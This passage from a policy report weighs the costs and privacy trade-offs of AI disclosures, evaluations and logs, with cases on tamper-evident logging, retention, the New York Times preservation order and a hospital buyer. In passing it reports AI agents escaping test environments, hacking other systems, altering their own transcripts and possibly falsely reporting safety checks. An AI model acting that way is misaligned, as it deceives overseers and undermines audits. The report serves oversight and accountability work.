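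Anyone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. To make this detectable, the developer can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every night. If someone rewrites Monday's log on Wednesday, the recomputed hash won't match the one the auditor received on Monday night. The auditor doesn't need to see the log until there is a reason to check it, so sending the hashes reveals almost nothing to competitors.

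With separate custody, another team or organisation keeps the log, and neither the agent nor the people who run it can change the stored copy. This is especially important for agents that can hack, such as the agents that altered parts of their own transcripts in the July attack.

These measures don't prove that an entry was true when it was recorded. If an agent falsely reports that it ran a safety check, or alters its transcript before the software stores it, a hash chain will preserve the false report or altered transcript.

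A hash chain also can't reveal a run that nobody logged. An auditor could look for missing runs by comparing the log with a separate record, such as computing bills. If the bills list 1,000 runs and the log contains 940, the auditor should ask about the other 60.

### Mandatory audits and the Commission's powers

METR and OpenAI's four assessors all needed the developer's invitation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors can see and what they compare it with. If they only check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer with a vague framework can pass easily.

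Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models without an invitation from their providers, restrict the models' access to the market and fine the providers, The Next Web reported that month. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, so it has more reason to trust answers to these requests than voluntary statements.

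The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. If investigators used these powers to obtain internal records, they could examine questions that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack left out, such as how OpenAI responded to earlier warnings. But some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing, so the Commission may first have to establish that it has the right to request information.

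## What each level costs and how to choose between them

A regulator that can demand any record still has to decide which ones are worth obtaining. Disclosures mostly take staff time and create legal risk. Evaluations need computing power, experts and time before a release. Storing logs costs little, but reading them is expensive, and they often contain private conversations.

### Staff time and legal risk for disclosures

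If ten employees each spend four weeks on a system card, and each employee's time costs $5,000 a week, the card costs $200,000, not counting the tests it describes. That is a small expense for a large developer but a serious one for a startup. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt smaller companies from publishing safety frameworks.

The legal risk can be much larger, because copyright owners can use a detailed disclosure as evidence. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, and The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

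The publishers suing OpenAI claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Under US law, copyright owners who choose statutory damages generally receive at least $750 for each infringed work. If the publishers won on every work, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. They are unlikely to win that much, because a court could count many articles as one work or decide that the training was legal as fair use.

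### Computing, experts and delay for evaluations

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or about $1.84 per attempt. The cost varied widely. They skipped one model on a web browsing test because they expected that run to cost about $20,000.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the cost of taking one agent once through each of the leaderboard's tests. These are some of the figures:

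| Test | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench Airline (50 customer service tasks) | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA (165 research questions) | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 programming tasks) | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (300 web tasks) | $276 | $1,610 |

Spending more doesn't always produce a better result. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their scores were only two percentage points apart.

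Longer tasks cost more to evaluate. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. One evaluation costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). About $1,300 of that pays for a small model to grade the work. A stronger grader would cost about $16,600, more than running the agent.

Repeating a test multiplies its cost. Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each combination of model and test once, and eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000. Hugging Face argues that universities, journalists and even government institutes are now limited more by money than by technical ability. If so, only developers may be able to afford reliable tests of their own models.

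Experts and materials can cost more than the computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build a hacking test with serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million. Irregular avoided this expense in FrontierCyber by using products with no previously identified flaws.

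Testing also takes time, which developers are reluctant to give. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection that has a usage limit, so even a well-funded tester may be unable to run a large test.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Ndzomga suggests using only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solves a task, the task's value for telling agents apart is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when half of the agents solve the task and 0.0475 when only 5% do.

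The filter removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. Running one agent through the leaderboard's tests costs a median of about $800, so the filter would save roughly $350 to $560 if costs fell in proportion to the number of tasks. Even in the least favourable comparison, the best selection method ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Its predictions of the agents' scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds.

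A company choosing between two agents could therefore use the shorter test. I would not use it to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because that depends on the actual score. The filter also removes the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, and solving those tasks may be the first sign of a new dangerous capability.

Another way to save money is to stop an agent early. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed. The method preserved agents' success rates and rankings while using far fewer tokens. But a tester who stops an agent early would miss any harm it would have done later, such as deleting a database on its last step.

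Limiting how much compute each agent can use also saves money, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that this can make a model look less capable than it is.

Testers can save money without weakening the test by sharing their results. Hugging Face points out that developers, universities and auditors often pay for nearly the same evaluation, and recommends publishing the full results in a common format. Hugging Face hosts such results, so it has an interest in their publication, but the argument is sound.

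Reading the transcripts of a test usually costs less than running it again. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens, and the agent rereads everything at every step. It processes about five million tokens, while a model that reads the finished transcript once processes 100,000. Discounts for repeated text narrow the difference in cost in practice. Kirgis and colleagues make the same argument, although they acknowledge that good log analysis takes time and money.

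### A week of ChatGPT conversations

Logs of ordinary use are much larger. We can estimate what it would cost to store and read a week of conversations with ChatGPT, using these assumptions:

- Users send 2.5 billion messages a day, the figure for mid-2025 in UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That makes 17.5 billion messages a week.
- A message and its answer together contain 500 tokens, which take up 2,000 bytes. Hidden reasoning and attached files are not included.
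- Storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month.
- A model reads each message and answer once and writes a 20-token verdict. Its instructions add a negligible number of tokens.
- The reading model costs what Kapoor and colleagues listed in September 2025. Per million tokens of input and output, these prices were $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, and $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1.
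- The model flags one exchange in 1,000. A person who costs $50 an hour then spends two minutes checking each flag.

The week's text comes to 35 terabytes, or 8.75 trillion tokens.

| Cost | All conversations | 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for a month | $700 | $7 |
| Reading by Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.0 million | $10,000 |
| Reading by GPT-5 | $14 million | $144,000 |
| Reading by Claude Opus 4.1 | $158 million | $1.6 million |
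| People checking the flags | $29 million | $292,000 |

Storing the text costs almost nothing compared with reading it. Attached files would raise the storage cost somewhat. OpenAI reported in 2026 that multimedia made up 7.8% of messages. If each of those messages came with a one-megabyte file, storage would cost about $28,000 a month, still much less than reading the text.

Whether the model or people's time costs more depends on which model does the reading. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, people's time costs about 29 times as much as the model, so a better model that raised fewer false alarms could pay for itself. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model costs over five times as much as people's time.

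These figures are rough. Doubling the length of exchanges would double the cost of storage and the model's input. A developer would pay less than the list price to use its own model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so having a model read the exchanges may already be much cheaper.

A 1% sample is enough for many questions. If a harmful behaviour occurs in one exchange in a million, there will be about 17,500 cases in the week and about 175 in the sample, enough to estimate the rate. At one in a billion, there will be 17 or 18 cases, and the sample has about an 84% chance of missing them all. A sample also can't identify everyone who was harmed.

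### How long providers keep conversations

Conversations can contain medical details, passwords and business plans, and the longer a provider keeps them, the longer someone has to steal or misuse them. Deleting them protects users but also destroys evidence, so the provider's retention period limits how far back an investigator can look.

| Product or rule | How long logs last |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat |
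| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer decides, with deleted chats gone within 30 days |
| OpenAI's standard API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI's API with zero retention | OpenAI never stores the inputs or outputs |
| Anthropic's default in 2025 | 30 days, or up to two years for violations of its usage policies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A legal minimum of six months |

The OpenAI periods come from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and each has an exception for legal obligations. Ezell and colleagues report the Anthropic periods.

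A company that uses a high-risk system can't meet a six-month minimum with logs that a provider keeps for only 30 days, so it should keep its own. But European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so the company also has to decide when to delete its logs.

Zero-retention contracts give the strongest privacy, but if a customer misuses the model, the provider has no conversation to examine. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict conditions for getting such a contract. For other customers, they recommend a default retention period that the developer can extend if an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer in risky settings, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

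### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court can override a provider's normal retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles, and wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced them. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan and the standard API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero retention. Consumers who deleted a chat expecting it to disappear within 30 days therefore had less protection than these business customers.

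OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites the news organisations chose.

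The parties then fought over who could read the logs. The court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with users' identities removed. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of them were irrelevant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. That would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations. But Magistrate Judge Ona Wang considered the sample relevant to damages and OpenAI's fair use defence as well as to copying.

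OpenAI had offered to search the sample for text from Times articles and hand over only the matches, or to provide statistics on how people used ChatGPT. Either would have exposed fewer users, but the Times refused both. It would have had to trust OpenAI's search, which might also have missed paraphrased articles.

The National Law Review lists three of the protections for users that the judge relied on: a sample of 20 million logs instead of tens of billions, the removal of identities, and an order restricting how the parties could use the evidence. Access was also limited to the lawyers. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the decision on January 5, 2026.

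The dispute continued in March, when Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. They alleged that OpenAI had removed so much from the 20 million conversations that the sample was unusable (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations false. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions.

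Anyone who keeps logs for safety reasons should expect that a court may later want them for something else. Sampling the logs and removing names reduce the harm to users, but someone has to check that the remaining text is still enough to answer the safety question.

### Trade secrets and copying

Developers have commercial reasons to keep logs private, especially the model's reasoning. A transcript may contain a secret system prompt or describe internal tools. A rival could train its own model on the transcripts, a practice called distillation. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the steps that led to an answer. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one reason.

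There is good evidence that a model's reasoning can help someone copy its abilities. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model, and they became much better at reasoning. Another team that year substantially improved a model's mathematics by training it on only 1,000 examples that included reasoning from a Google model.

Published transcripts can also spoil a test, because agents sometimes find its answers online.

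Kirgis and colleagues think anonymisation and restricted access can address these concerns. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest redacting the logs in incident reports. There are three main ways to limit what a developer reveals:

- **Redaction** works well for names, passwords and system prompts that don't affect the question. It works badly if the secret is also the evidence, such as an instruction that caused an accident.
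- **Sampling** reduces how much a rival could copy, and a sample is often enough to estimate how common a behaviour is. But even 1,000 published examples of reasoning could be useful to a copier, so a small sample isn't automatically safe to publish.
- **Restricted access** lets a few people read the full transcripts on the developer's computers without downloading them. Staff-like access is the most extensive form. The public then has to trust those readers.

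The worry about copying is a strong argument against publishing large numbers of raw transcripts, but it applies much less to showing them to a few investigators who can't download them.

### A procedure for choosing a record

These costs and risks suggest a procedure:

1. Write down the question, including the model version, the circumstances and the decision that depends on the answer.
2. List the possible answers and ask which records would differ between them.
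3. Choose the least intrusive record that would settle the question. A published statement usually exposes less than a test, and a test on invented data exposes less than users' conversations.
4. Decide who may see the record, what they may publish, and when they must delete it.

Cost matters in the third step too, but only when choosing between records that would settle the question. If no available record can settle it, the person asking has to narrow the question or decide without an answer.

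### A hospital buying a model

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft the summaries that patients take home. "Is the model safe?" is too broad a question, but one part of it is whether the model leaves a known allergy out of more than one summary in 1,000.

The least intrusive record that would work here is an evaluation on the hospital's own old notes, with the names removed. The model card won't settle the question, because the developer didn't test the model on this hospital's notes. Other customers' logs might help, but they would expose information about other hospitals' patients.

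By the 3/n rule for clean tests, the hospital needs about 3,000 summaries with no omissions. If each note has 3,000 tokens and each summary has 500, generating the summaries would cost about $26 at the GPT-5 prices above. If a clinician takes two minutes to check each summary and costs $100 an hour, checking them all would cost $10,000.

A model that omits allergies in only 0.05% of summaries would have a 22% chance of passing this test, so the hospital might want a larger sample and a rule that allows a few errors.

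The hospital also needs to know whether the provider will keep patients' notes or train on them. It should read the contract and the provider's retention policy, since no test of the model would show this. A zero-retention contract would keep the notes out of the provider's logs. The hospital should then keep its own logs of real use, let only the staff who investigate errors see them, and set a deletion date that meets its legal duties.

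### A regulator setting a threshold

Suppose a regulator is considering lowering a reporting threshold from 10²⁶ training operations to 10²⁵. It wants to know whether models trained with between those two amounts can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network.

The regulator needs each model's training compute and a test result for the same version. Developers could confidentially give it the individual compute figures, which Anthropic's public statement left out. Customers' conversations would add little, since few would contain such an attack.

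If the test cost as much as PaperBench, running it eight times on each of ten models would cost about $760,000. The regulator should use the full test and give the models enough computing power. It also needs some of the transcripts to check for cheating and faulty tasks. If any model passes, the higher threshold misses at least one dangerous model. If every model fails, the case for keeping the higher threshold depends on how well the testers drew out the models' abilities.

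The regulator could publish the scores and its reasoning but keep the compute figures confidential. It could delete the transcripts once developers have had a chance to challenge the results, and keep the scores until it next reviews the threshold.

### An investigator after an accident

Suppose the hospital buys the model, and a patient has a severe reaction to penicillin after a summary omits the allergy. The investigator should first ask the hospital and the provider to suspend deletion of any records of the run that produced the summary. If the patient fell ill six weeks after the summary was written, a provider with a 30-day retention limit would already have deleted its copy. Under a zero-retention contract, only the hospital could have a copy.

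The investigator first needs to know whether the model received the patient's allergy information, which the input to that one run would show. If the information was missing, the investigator should examine the hospital's record system and doesn't need the model's reasoning or other patients' summaries.

If the allergy was in the input, the investigator can replay the run on the same model version and test possible causes, such as an instruction to keep summaries short. If the omissions began after an update, the investigator needs the change log. Tracing the error to particular training data should come last, because the most accurate method can take several times as much computing as training did.

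A narrow inquiry like this could take a few days and cost far less than METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which cost about $400,000 in model use. The hospital's investigator and a clinician could read the full log of the single run, and should keep it until any appeal or lawsuit is over. The public report could leave out the patient's details.
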